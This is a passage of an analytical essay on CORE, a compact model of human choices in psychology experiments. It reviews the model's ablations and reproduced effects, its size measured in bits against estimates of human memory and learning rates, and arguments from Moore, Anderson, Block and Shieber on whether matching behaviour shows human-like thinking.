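| Full model | 0.439 |
| Stores whole inputs instead of prediction errors | 0.447 |
| Ordinary tokens instead of phonemes | 0.451 |
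| No forgetting | 0.462 |
| One layer instead of six | 0.605 |

The stack of layers matters by far the most. With one layer, CORE predicts worse than the Transformer, probably because it cannot link choices to outcomes. But this version also has far fewer parameters and memories than the full model. A single layer with as many parameters as the other six combined would better test whether the hierarchy itself is responsible.

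Second, a model that cannot forget can replace an old association only by storing a new one under a similar key, so information from an earlier game may interfere with predictions for the current one.

The benefit of phonemes is harder to interpret, because most participants would have read the instructions rather than heard them. The vectors alone take up 1,750,016 parameters with ordinary tokens, compared with 11,136 with phonemes. The version with ordinary tokens fitted the training data better than the full model, with an average of 0.413, but predicted held-out sessions worse, possibly because it memorised particular wordings. Letters would also have kept the number of vectors small, but Binz and Schulz do not report testing them, so the advantage of phonemes may have nothing to do with sound.

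Storing prediction errors, one of the best-known principles in the psychology of learning, improved the average score by only 0.007. Binz and Schulz trained each version once, from a single random starting point, and do not report how much scores vary with the starting point. The effect of removing layers is too large for this variation to matter, but the smallest differences are less certain.

### Simulated participants

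Binz and Schulz also let CORE take part in experiments by itself, the kind of test in which critics had found fault with Centaur. An AI system wrote one program to run each experiment and another to test for the main effects reported in the original study. The researchers counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the reported direction. If a study had reported no difference, they counted that result as reproduced if CORE showed no significant difference either.

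| Area | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
| Learning from rewards | 10 of 11 |
| Risky choices and choices over time | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning categories and functions | 9 of 14 |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 |
| Total | 50 of 67 |

Some of the seventeen failures involve knowledge that people already have before an experiment. CORE detected ungrammatical sentences no more often than chance and failed to interpret familiar compound words correctly. The only English in its training data comes from transcripts of experiments, so it had little opportunity to learn which sentences are grammatical or what most compounds mean.

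CORE also failed to reproduce some of the ways people learn and plan. In one experiment, people learned two sorting rules better when they practised one at a time than when the two alternated, but CORE did not show this advantage. In another, CORE improved over the trials but people did not. It also did not reproduce a sign of planning in one of three two-stage experiments. CORE has no separate mechanism for planning, and Binz and Schulz suggest adding one.

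In the last six failures, the effect was in the right direction but not statistically significant. Some of these effects don't appear reliably in people either. When Binz and Schulz repeatedly drew new samples of the original size from the human data, those effects reached significance in only 65 to 85 per cent of the samples.

CORE did worse with parts removed. It reproduced 42 of the 67 effects without forgetting, and 22 with only one layer. The one-layer version kept simple preferences but lost most effects that depend on learning during the experiment. The article doesn't give this count for Centaur or the Transformer, so it doesn't establish that CORE, when run by itself, behaves more like people than those models do.

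The 75 per cent success rate applies to a selected set of effects, from 47 of the 137 experiments. Binz and Schulz left out experiments that required typed answers, and effects that depended on reaction times, age, ratings or clinical diagnoses. They also dropped effects that did not appear in the human data under the same analysis, which is reasonable because CORE should not fail for missing an effect that the people did not show. But the rate does not cover the kinds of behaviour that the other steps excluded, or measure how large the effects were. A difference can be significant in both people and CORE but much larger in one of them.

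### Learning and forgetting inside CORE

While CORE was running the simulated experiments, Binz and Schulz recorded its learning rates and forgetting factors. They converted each forgetting factor into a timescale, the number of steps until a stored association falls to about 37 per cent of its original strength:

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln \alpha}.$$

A factor of 0.9 gives a timescale of about 9.5 steps. The median timescale was 8 steps in the first layer and 43 in the fourth, so the fourth layer typically retains information for longer. The median learning rate fell from 0.44 in the first layer to 0.17 in the last. Higher layers therefore follow the latest input less closely and average over more of the session.

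The learning rates also changed within a game. Someone who estimates a machine's payout by averaging everything it has paid should adjust the estimate less with each new result. The second result moves the average halfway towards it, and the tenth moves it a tenth of the way. In CORE's fifth layer, learning rates fell on average during a game in 89 of 128 dimensions. In the dimension with the clearest pattern, they fell in 15 of 17 experiments, but Binz and Schulz had chosen that dimension because its learning rates fell.

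In 94 of the 128 dimensions, memory timescales became shorter on average when one game ended and another began. Binz and Schulz connect this with event segmentation theory, in which people build a mental model of the current event and reset it when a new one starts. Nobody programmed CORE to reset its memory at these points. But when a new game has new odds, information about the old odds becomes useless, so any efficient learner should discard it. The resemblance to people may therefore come from the structure of the experiments.

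Binz and Schulz concede that CORE's "principles are interpretable, but its computations are not". Its formulas describe a memory that stores prediction errors under keys, but they don't specify which features of a situation should determine the key. CORE learns this from the data, along with how to set its queries, learning rates and forgetting factors. These learned transformations use about 393,000 parameters, or 87 per cent of the model, and no psychological theory specifies them.

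A good score also doesn't guarantee that the principles built into a model are the ones that produced the data. In the grant proposal, Binz suggests checking this by generating choices from models whose mechanisms are known, then testing whether the analysis identifies the right mechanism. Binz and Schulz do not report such a test for CORE. If the version of CORE with prediction errors also scored better on data from a model without them, its small advantage on human data would be weak evidence that people use prediction errors.

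### Would CORE work in a new experiment?

Every study in CORE's test also contributed sessions to its training, so the results cover only new sessions of familiar studies. Oh and Gobet found that model size barely matters in this kind of test. The results do not show whether CORE can predict behaviour in experiments that were not in its training data. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new cover stories, altered tasks and a new kind of problem, but Binz and Schulz report no such tests for CORE.

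CORE would probably do best on new experiments similar to those in its training data, such as another slot-machine task with the usual wording. It would probably do worse on experiments with unfamiliar words. A base model that has never seen a gardening experiment has still learned from other texts what trees and watering are, but CORE may have no useful information about such words unless they appeared in its training transcripts. Its failures on language tasks also suggest this, and those tasks came from studies it was trained on.

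Researchers could test this directly by leaving whole studies out of training. Training CORE once takes about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so leaving out each of the 62 studies in turn would take about two months on one, or a few days on twenty.

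## Do small models show that human cognition is simple?

In *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), the computer scientist and physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that if a network can write as well as ChatGPT does, then human language and the patterns of thinking behind it must be "simpler and more 'law like'" than anyone had thought. He thinks training has captured these laws implicitly in the network, and he hopes researchers will one day write them down.

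His argument begins with the number of possible word sequences. English has about 40,000 fairly common words, which can form 1.6 billion pairs, more than 60 trillion sequences of three, and more sequences of 20 than there are particles in the universe. People have not written nearly enough text for anyone to estimate how likely each sequence is by counting examples. A model that gives sensible probabilities to new sentences must therefore use regularities, including those of grammar and logic. For example, someone who has written that all fish are blue and that this animal is not blue may well write next that it is not a fish.

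This shows that language is far simpler than a list of every possible sentence with its probability, but that is a very weak standard for simplicity. The regularities could still amount to a few laws or to billions of separate facts, and ChatGPT's size is at least as consistent with billions of facts as with a few laws. Wolfram says the network has 175 billion parameters and learned from a few hundred billion words. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English contains about one bit of information per character. At five characters a word, 300 billion words would come to 1.5 trillion bits, so the network is larger than a well-compressed copy of its training text would be.

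Wolfram acknowledges that the network compresses its training text very little and is probably far from the shortest possible description of language. He also traced the path a text takes through the network's vector space as the model adds words, and found no apparent law in it. A short description that predicted language about as well as ChatGPT does would better support his claim. CORE is an attempt at such a description for choices in experiments.

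### Counting bits instead of parameters

Wolfram unintentionally shows how misleading parameter counts can be. He trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on some 10 million examples of a made-up language that consists only of brackets. Its one rule is that every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket later on. A program can check this by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The total must never fall below zero and must end at zero. The network did well on short sequences but failed on long ones, and in one case it gave a probability of 15 per cent to a closing bracket that had no partner. It had not fully learned this simple rule, although it had almost as many parameters as CORE.

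A better measure is description length. Suppose a researcher wants to send a colleague a record of someone's choices in as few bits as possible. The researcher can send a model first, then use its predictions to abbreviate the record, with short codes for likely choices and long codes for unlikely ones. A choice to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The total is

$$L = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{choices given the model}).$$

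The second term is the negative log-likelihood, measured in bits instead of nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

For example, suppose the person made 100 choices and picked left 70 times, in no particular order. Without a model, the record takes 100 bits. A model that gives left a probability of 0.7 reduces this to 88.1 bits, but the researcher also has to send the number 0.7. If the colleague knows that it will be one of the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, sending it takes 3.5 bits. The total is 91.6 bits, so the model saves space overall, though it would not for a record of only ten choices. A model that lists all 100 choices predicts them perfectly, but it saves nothing because sending the list takes 100 bits.

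The marginal likelihood, which Binz and Schulz used to penalise CORE for unnecessary flexibility, gives almost the same answer without the need to pick eleven values. The probability of the record of 100 choices, averaged over every value of the parameter between 0 and 1, corresponds to 91.3 bits. At the best value, 0.7, it corresponds to 88.1 bits. The difference of about 3 bits is the information needed to specify the parameter.

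### What CORE costs in bits

The same subtraction works for CORE, although Binz and Schulz do not carry it out. CORE's negative log marginal likelihood is 3,498,133 nats, and its negative log-likelihood on the training data is 3,066,566. The difference, about 432,000 nats or 623,000 bits, is the information needed to specify CORE's parameters. This is 78 kilobytes, about as much as 13,000 words of plain text. The same parameters would take 905 kilobytes if stored at 16 bits each.

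The cost is so much lower because most of the parameters need very little precision. Binz and Schulz's calculation uses the Laplace approximation, which assumes that the plausible settings form a bell curve around the trained values. For a single parameter with trained value $w$, the cost in nats is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\delta w^2 + \ln\frac{F+\delta}{\delta}\right].$$

Here $F$ measures how sharply the fit worsens when the parameter moves, and $\delta$ expresses how close to zero one expected the parameter to be beforehand. If the fit hardly depends on the parameter, $F$ and the logarithm are both close to zero. The more the fit depends on the parameter's exact value, the larger $F$ is and the more bits the parameter takes. CORE's parameters take about 1.4 bits each on average.

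The 78 kilobytes figure is a rough estimate. Binz and Schulz treated every parameter separately, which tends to overestimate the size when several parameters interact. They also estimated $F$ from the training gradients, an approximation that can err in either direction, and chose $\delta$ for each layer after training. The figure excludes the program that runs CORE and the software that turns English spelling into phonemes, which contains information about pronunciation that CORE did not have to learn.

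Comparing CORE with the version that uses ordinary tokens shows why both parts of the description matter.

| Version of CORE | Parameters | Choices given the parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | 78 KB | 553 KB | 631 KB |
| Ordinary tokens | 127 KB | 524 KB | 651 KB |

The version with ordinary tokens saves 29 kilobytes on the choices, but its parameters take up 49 kilobytes more, so the whole description is longer. It also predicts held-out sessions worse, which fits with this result.

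In both versions, most of the description consists of choices that the model could not fully predict. On held-out sessions, CORE scores 0.44 nats (0.63 bits) per choice, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two equally likely options. Some of the 0.63 bits must be due to randomness in people's choices, and some may be due to patterns that CORE missed. The results show only that the part of behaviour CORE predicts can be described compactly.

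The length of the best description also depends on what is in the data. Adding 10 kilobytes to CORE's parameters shortens the total description only if it shortens the record by more than 10 kilobytes, which is 0.011 bits per choice over the 7 million training choices. A pattern that affects choices in most experiments can easily save that much. But knowledge that people used in only one small experiment could take more bits to describe than it saved, and the shortest description would then leave it out. A compact model of this collection may therefore omit much that people know but rarely needed in these experiments.

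### What the button presses leave out

The average training session contains 87 choices. If each were between two buttons, the session could reveal at most 87 bits about the participant. Even if every choice were among all 26 buttons that CORE can predict, the limit would be about 410 bits. An experiment of this kind can therefore show only a tiny part of what a person knows, however good the model is.

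The experiments in the collection typically lasted less than an hour, so, as Binz and Schulz point out, they cannot show how people learn and remember things over weeks or months. They also reveal little about what participants had learned beforehand, which probably explains some of CORE's failures on language tasks. CORE does not have to hold a conversation or predict what participants typed, and the transcripts give it written descriptions of the shapes, faces or words that participants had to recognise on the screen for themselves.

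### How much information people store

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much people know. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, did this for English. For each aspect of the language, they estimated how uncertain a child is before learning it and subtracted the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

$$\Delta H = H[R] - H[R \mid D].$$

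$R$ is what the child has to learn, such as the meaning of a word, and $D$ is the evidence the child learns it from. The table shows the results for an average adult.

| What the speaker has learned | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375–1,500 |
| How words sound | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| What words mean | 12,000,000 | 553,809–40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
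| Sentence structure | 697 | 134–1,394 |
| Total | 12.5 million | 0.8–40.8 million |

To measure the information in sentence structure, Mollica and Piantadosi counted the ways to group a sentence's words. "Bill met John" has two possible groupings, with "met" attached to either "Bill" or "John", so identifying the right one takes 1 bit. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, which requires 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English.

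The estimate for word frequency comes from 251 people who judged which of two words was more common. They were right 76.6 per cent of the time, about as often as if they sorted words into four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word. The estimate for meanings assumes that a word's meaning is a region in a 300-dimensional space and that locating it takes about 1 bit per dimension. For 40,000 words and idioms, this gives 12 million bits.

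Mollica and Piantadosi stress that these are rough estimates. There is no accepted theory of what word meanings consist of, so the estimate for them, the largest in the table, is also one of the least certain. The estimates leave out intonation, the conventions of conversation and knowledge of which words tend to go together. The figure for sentence structure may also be too low, since it covers how words group together but not what role each group plays.

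If the estimates are roughly right, they support Wolfram's claim for some parts of language and count against it for others. Sentence structure takes so few bits that a short set of laws could describe it. But word meanings account for 96 per cent of the total, and much of this information is arbitrary. Nothing about dogs explains why English speakers call them "dogs", so learners can't work out the word from a general law and have to memorise it. Even if children were born with 40,000 concepts and only had to learn which word goes with which, as the lower bound for meanings assumes, they would still need 553,809 bits.

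In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated that human memory as a whole holds about $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes. He used several methods, based on how fast people take in and lose information and on how much they would need to store to perform as they do. Mollica and Piantadosi explain one method, which treats each remembered picture as a random code. Suppose someone studies 1,000 pictures and later mistakes a tenth of the new pictures for ones they have seen. With 10-bit codes, there would be only 1,024 possible codes, and new pictures would match a stored one much more than a tenth of the time. Codes of about 13 bits would produce the observed error rate.

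This counts only the information needed for the test. Someone who recognises a photograph may also remember who was in it and where they first saw it. Hunter criticised Landauer's estimates in 1988, and Landauer titled his reply *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*. An estimate of what people have stored does not measure how much they could store or how complicated the processes that use it are. Landauer suggested that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than its memories need.

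### Ten bits a second

People's actions seem to carry little information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits per second. For example, an advanced typist produces two words per second, which is 10 bits per second at five characters per word and one bit per character. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

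Tasks that require little movement give similar figures. A deck of 52 cards can be in about $2^{226}$ orders, and a record holder memorised one after looking at the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. The contest record for memorising binary digits corresponds to 4.9 bits per second. The estimates that Zheng and Meister collected for reading and for recognising objects are higher, between 28 and 50 bits per second, so the figure of 10 bits per second is an order of magnitude, not a precise limit. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells for colour vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

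These rates count only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, also described the result in Scientific American as a speed limit on conscious thought.

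Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious processing, but mainly as a way of storing information. Their example is an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Kittens normally see edges at all angles across 180 degrees, but these saw only a range of about 40 degrees. Adapting to this takes $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. This suggests that the brain may learn little from such exposure, but it does not answer Sauerbrei's point, because controlling one's legs from moment to moment may use a lot of information that the brain does not need to store.

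A low rate of output also does not mean that the output is simple to produce. A chess player who judges whether White is winning gives a one-bit answer, but may have to consider many continuations to reach it. Someone who names an object in a photograph has to extract a few bits from millions.

Zheng and Meister use the rate to calculate an upper limit on how much a person can learn. Someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire about $3 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Landauer's estimate is within this limit, at about 3 per cent of it. The estimate for language also fits easily, because learning 12.5 million bits in 18 years requires about 1,900 bits per day, which would take just over three minutes at 10 bits per second.

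### A small mechanism can acquire a lot of knowledge

These estimates differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| CORE's parameters | about 78 kilobytes |
| What an adult has learned about English | about 1.6 megabytes |
| What an adult remembers | about 125 megabytes |
| Everything in the human genome | at most 0.8 gigabytes |
| Everything learned in 100 years | at most 4 gigabytes |
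| The strengths of all connections in the brain | at most 50 terabytes |

The first row describes something close to a learning mechanism, while the second and third describe knowledge that a mechanism has acquired. A program that stores each new word with its meaning needs only a few lines, and it stays the same length when its dictionary grows from ten words to 40,000. Similarly, people could all learn by a fairly simple procedure and still know a vast number of different things.

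CORE partly separates the two, because its parameters are fixed while its memories fill up during a session. It has no information about the decades of memories that a real participant brings. But the 78 kilobytes may contain facts as well as a mechanism, since CORE may have learned from its 137 training experiments that, for example, people prefer more points to fewer. Nobody has worked out how much of the 78 kilobytes such facts take up.

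Genetics provides independent evidence that the innate mechanism is compact. Zheng and Meister calculate that the genome contains at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, even if every part of it affects the brain. Specifying the strength of every connection in an adult brain would take up to $5 \times 10^{14}$ bits, over 80,000 times as many. The genome therefore cannot specify each connection individually, so the brain must develop according to much shorter rules. For example, the millions of neurons in the human retina belong to only about 100 types. Since neurons of the same type follow the same rules, a change to one gene can alter connections in thousands of places.

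The genome's upper limit is still about 10,000 times the estimated size of CORE's parameters. Zheng and Meister call this limit a vast overestimate, so the true figure could be close to CORE's or far above it. A person's innate learning mechanism is therefore small compared with the brain it builds, but it may not be small enough for a psychologist to write down.

Large language models also combine a short learning procedure with a lot of acquired information. The instructions for training one take up far less space than its billions of parameters. Those parameters contain facts from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which is one reason ChatGPT's size is a poor measure of the complexity of a single human mind.

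The game of twenty questions shows how behaviour can carry little information but depend on a lot of knowledge. One player thinks of something, and the other tries to identify it by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Zheng and Meister point out that if the guesser usually wins, the thinker has chosen from about a million possibilities, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. The choice amounts to only 20 bits. But to make it, the thinker has to know of roughly a million things, and to answer the questions, they have to know something about the one they chose. If the same person spends an hour choosing between two slot machines, hardly any of this knowledge affects the choices, and a model can predict them well without it.

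Studying the same people for longer would help separate the learning mechanism from people's knowledge. Binz and Schulz suggest collecting data over weeks and months, outside the laboratory, and adding a long-term memory to CORE. If the extended model could predict people's behaviour by storing more and more about each person, while the number of shared parameters stayed small, that would be much stronger evidence for a compact learning mechanism than the present results. If the number of shared parameters had to grow with every new kind of activity, that would show that CORE is compact mostly because of the experiments used.

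## Can matching behaviour ever show that a system thinks as people do?

A small model can predict a person's choices well and still work differently from the person. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that, even for very simple machines, no amount of data is enough by itself to rule out every wrong model.

### Experiments on a closed box

Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step the experimenter chooses an input, such as which button to press, and sees the machine's output, but can't open the machine. Its next state depends only on its current state and the input, and its output depends only on its current state. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same outputs in that experiment but different outputs in a further one.

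Suppose a box has one button and one lamp, and the lamp stays off for 100 presses. The box may contain a machine with a single state, in which the lamp is off, or a counter that turns the lamp on at the 101st press. One more press would distinguish between these two, but it would not rule out a counter that turns the lamp on at the 1,001st press.

Other differences would stay hidden however long the experiment lasted. A machine that alternates between two states, with the lamp off in both, always gives the same outputs as the machine with one state. The two machines are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

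The experimenter can learn more if the machine's size has a known limit. If the box has at most 50 states, a lamp that stays off for the first 50 presses will stay off for ever. By then the machine must have returned to an earlier state, so further presses can only repeat states in which the lamp was off. With several buttons the experiment takes longer, and it may require several copies of the machine, since some presses may lead to states with no way back. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, if the number of states is unknown, no algorithm can identify every machine of a closely related type, though experimenters can still identify a great many of them.

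People are harder to study than Moore's machines because their choices are partly random and nobody can return them to an earlier state to try a different input.

### Different representations, same predictions

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about what happens when someone imagines an object such as a chessboard. Some thought the mind uses something like a picture, while others thought it uses propositions, which are abstract statements such as "the knight attacks the king". The psychologist John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the question. A representation yields no predictions until a theory also specifies the processes that use it, so an experiment can only test the two together. If a prediction fails, a theorist can keep the representation and change the processes.

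To show this, Anderson defended a deliberately crude picture theory, in which images are grids of coloured dots with strings of words attached. Critics had objected that people can call up an image directly from a description such as "my living room", whereas raw pictures would have to be searched one by one. In Anderson's version, the attached words label each picture so that the right one can be found directly. The model also stores a chess position as several overlapping pictures, each showing a meaningful group of pieces. Losing one picture would therefore remove a meaningful part of the scene, and people tend to forget images in this way.

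More generally, one model can mimic another by translation. Suppose that the first model applies a process $T$ to its representations, and that $f$ translates these into the second model's representations without losing information. The second model can then use the process

$$T^* = f\,T\,f^{-1}.$$

Read from right to left, the formula translates the second model's representation into the first model's, applies the first model's computation, and translates the result back. The two models always give the same answers.

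For example, one model might store a picture of an arrow pointing at 30 degrees and turn it by 90 degrees, while another might store the number 30 and add 90. Both answer 120. If people take longer over larger turns, the first model can match this by turning its picture one degree at a time, but the second can predict the same response times by adding one degree at a time.

This mimicry has limits. The models may make different errors if the picture is too coarse to distinguish 30 degrees from 31 but the number can distinguish them. It is also strange for the model that uses a number to add one degree at a time when it could add 90 in a single step. Anderson accepts that simplicity and efficiency may narrow the choice, for instance between one common code for visual and verbal information and two separate ones. But he concludes that without decisive physiological data nobody can establish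 whether a representation is pictorial or propositional.

### Conversation from a table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means capable of thought or reason at all, not cleverer than average. He therefore rejects the view that anything that behaves intelligently enough is intelligent, whatever is inside it.

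Block first gives the strongest version he can of the view he opposes, which is that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody actually makes. This version leaves out the judge in Turing's test, because simple programs such as ELIZA can fool people and a judge might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style.

It also survives some older objections to defining mental states by behaviour. A perfect actor could behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any. But it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could always act intelligently, since pretending that well would seem to require intelligence. Block's machine is meant to be an unintelligent system that can do this.

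The machine stores a table of every possible opening remark, each with a reply that an imaginary Aunt Bertha might have given. For every possible response to that reply it stores another reply, and so on for an hour of conversation. It answers by finding the entry that matches the conversation so far and typing out the stored reply. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but it only looks up replies, and any intelligence in them is Aunt Bertha's.

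The argument assumes that the conversation has a time limit, since otherwise the table would be infinite. It does not assume that anyone could build the machine, because Block is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

The table would be vast. At 200 words a minute, a judge who did half the talking would say 6,000 words in an hour. At five characters a word and Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, that is 30,000 bits, or about $10^{9{,}000}$ different sequences of remarks.

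### Why nobody could build the table

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber agrees that such a machine is logically possible but argues, on statistical and physical grounds, that a short conversation could rule it out in practice.

The statistical step goes from the conversations a judge tries to those the judge doesn't. Shieber compares this with throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the patch probably covers more than half the board. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, and a judge picks $k$ of them at random. The probability that the machine handles more than three quarters of these is less than

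$$e^{-k/16}.$$

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. A machine that does well on a large random sample can therefore almost certainly handle most untested conversations.

The physical step is to work out how much storage a table would need to do this. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possibilities. Shieber imagines storing one bit in every region of the universe $10^{-35}$ metres across, the scale below which storing information would create a black hole. He gets $10^{184}$ bits and rounds this up to $10^{200}$. A table covering every conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, would need more than that, and people can say 140 words in under a minute. A stricter physical limit of $10^{120}$ bits reduces the length to about 400 characters. Even if the universe could hold $10^{1{,}200}$ bits, a table covering every 800-word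 conversation would not fit.

Any machine that passes enough random tests of this length must therefore work out at least some of its replies. As with Moore's machines, a limit on size lets an experimenter infer something about a machine's internal workings from its behaviour. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and accepts that another argument against the Turing test may succeed.

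### Could a model of human choices be a table?

The same calculation applies to models of people's choices. In a slot-machine task with two options and two outcomes, each trial can go in four ways. A session of 100 trials therefore has $4^{100}$ possible histories, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. A complete table would need a prediction for every history that could come before each choice:

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^{99} = \frac{4^{100}-1}{3} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{59}.$$

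Suppose each prediction took only one bit, enough to record "left" or "right" but not a probability. The next table shows how long a session each model could cover if it used all its parameters, at 16 bits each, only to store these predictions.

| Model | Storage | Longest session |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny network with 80 parameters | 1,280 bits | 5 trials |
| CORE | 7.2 million bits | 12 trials |
| Centaur's base model | 1.12 trillion bits | 20 trials |

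None of these models could be a complete table for 100 trials. But Shieber's statistical step does not apply exactly, because researchers test the models on histories that people produced, not on random ones. Hardly anyone keeps choosing a machine that never pays, so a table of common histories could be much smaller. Accurate predictions for held-out participants help to rule out this smaller table too. There are about $10^{12}$ possible histories after 20 trials, so unless people behave very regularly, few new participants will exactly match someone in the training data.

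A table that covers only events in the last three trials, however, needs just 64 entries, which would fit even in the tiny network. Such a table might predict quite well, and Centaur's size doesn't rule out its critics' suspicion that it relies on something similar in certain tasks.

Another trick needs almost no storage. Shieber describes a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. In a similar example from Block, a weak chess player faces two grandmasters at the same time and copies each one's moves against the other. Both tricks rely on the intelligence of people outside the system, so any measure of the system's size has to include that intelligence. A language model gets similar help when its transcript contains a person's earlier choices, but not when it takes part in an experiment by itself.

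### Two small learners with the same choices

Even if a model uses neither a table nor borrowed answers, it may be running a compact procedure that people don't use, just as insertion sort and merge sort are both short. The Q-learning formula provides an example closer to psychology. An "updater" keeps one running value for each option, changes it after each reward and then forgets the reward. A "record-keeper" remembers every reward and calculates the value only when it has to choose:

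$$Q = (1-\alpha)^n Q_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\,r_i.$$

Here $Q_0$ is the starting value, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $r_i$ the $i$-th of the $n$ rewards from that option. If the starting value is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.3 and the rewards are 1, 0 and 1, the updater's value goes from 0.5 to 0.65, then 0.455, then 0.6185. The record-keeper adds 0.343 × 0.5, 0.147 × 1, 0.21 × 0 and 0.3 × 1, which also comes to 0.6185.

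The same holds for every possible series of rewards. If both learners turn values into choices in the same way, no number of recorded choices can distinguish them. Yet only one of them remembers particular events, a difference a psychologist would care about.

### Evidence that could distinguish them

Response times might help distinguish the record-keeper from the updater. If the record-keeper adds up its rewards one at a time, it should slow down as the session goes on, while the updater should not. This is Pylyshyn's test, which requires effort to vary with the input in the same way in the model and the person. Anderson's argument still applies, because a theorist could give the updater a delay that grows with every trial. But the updater's procedure doesn't need that delay, whereas the record-keeper's slowing follows from how it works. If people also slowed down, their response times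 would favour the record-keeping explanation without proving it.

Procedures that give the same results when they work properly may fail in different ways, so errors can help tell them apart. A record-keeper can lose one early reward and keep the rest, but an updater cannot, because it has already merged that reward with the others. If people sometimes chose as though one reward had never happened, that would be evidence against the updater as a model of their thinking.

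A new task can also separate the two. Suppose the experimenter announces after the third trial that the first was a mistake and should not count. The record-keeper leaves it out and gets 0.545. The updater has only the number 0.6185 and no record of how much of it came from the first trial. In Moore's terms, the experimenter has added a button to the box. Two systems can match on one set of inputs but differ on a larger one, so transfer to new tasks is more informative than another thousand sessions of the old task.

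New tasks also protect against what Shieber calls a "cooked demo". If a questioner keeps to subjects that a program can handle, the conversation looks impressive to an outsider but is not evidence of general ability. A model tested only on experiments like those in its training data may likewise appear more general than it is, even if nobody intends this.

Changing a system's internal parts gives the most direct evidence, because it tests the mechanism that produces the behaviour. If erasing the record of one reward changes the next choice by the amount the formula predicts, the system was using that record. Researchers can make such changes in language models, but not yet in people.

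Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence they need. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, distinguishes "trustful" and "distrustful" positions on using language models in place of human participants. Trustful researchers accept a model if its responses correspond to people's and stay consistent during an interaction, at least for the circumstances they tested. Distrustful researchers reply that a flawed procedure can give the right results, so they want to know how the model works internally.

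Part of the disagreement is about purpose. A good match on similar surveys may be all that is needed to forecast a survey's result, but a match that both learners would achieve cannot show whether people remember individual rewards.

### Thinking, and thinking as people do

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role: what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. A desire for ice cream, for example, leads someone to take an ice cream only if they recognise it as one and don't think that accepting it would oblige them to return the favour. The desire's effects depend on the person's beliefs and other desires, so a list of inputs and outputs cannot define it. For a functionalist, anything with the right organisation of inputs, internal states and outputs thinks, whether it is made of neurons or transistors.

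A functionalist can agree with Block about the table machine because, although it gives the right replies, its entries don't interact as beliefs and desires do. Shieber's argument shows that a machine which passes a long enough test must be organised in some other way, but not that its states interact as beliefs and desires do.

To define the right organisation, functionalists also need to specify which internal states matter and how they must be connected. Malicki proves that for every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is another with the same behaviour whose internal states can all be identified from behaviour alone. If functionalism only required a system to match the behaviour of a suitable Turing machine, it would therefore add little to behaviourism.

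Block also doubts functionalism itself. He imagines a body run by a crowd of tiny people who together carry out the functional organisation of a human mind. One could argue that such a system has no mind of its own. Some functionalists reply that they would still consider a close friend intelligent if the friend turned out to be like this, because internal differences that never affect behaviour are irrelevant. The table machine undermines this reply, because its internal difference from a person does seem relevant. But it does not settle whether the crowd thinks, because the crowd has the organisation that functionalists require and the table does not.

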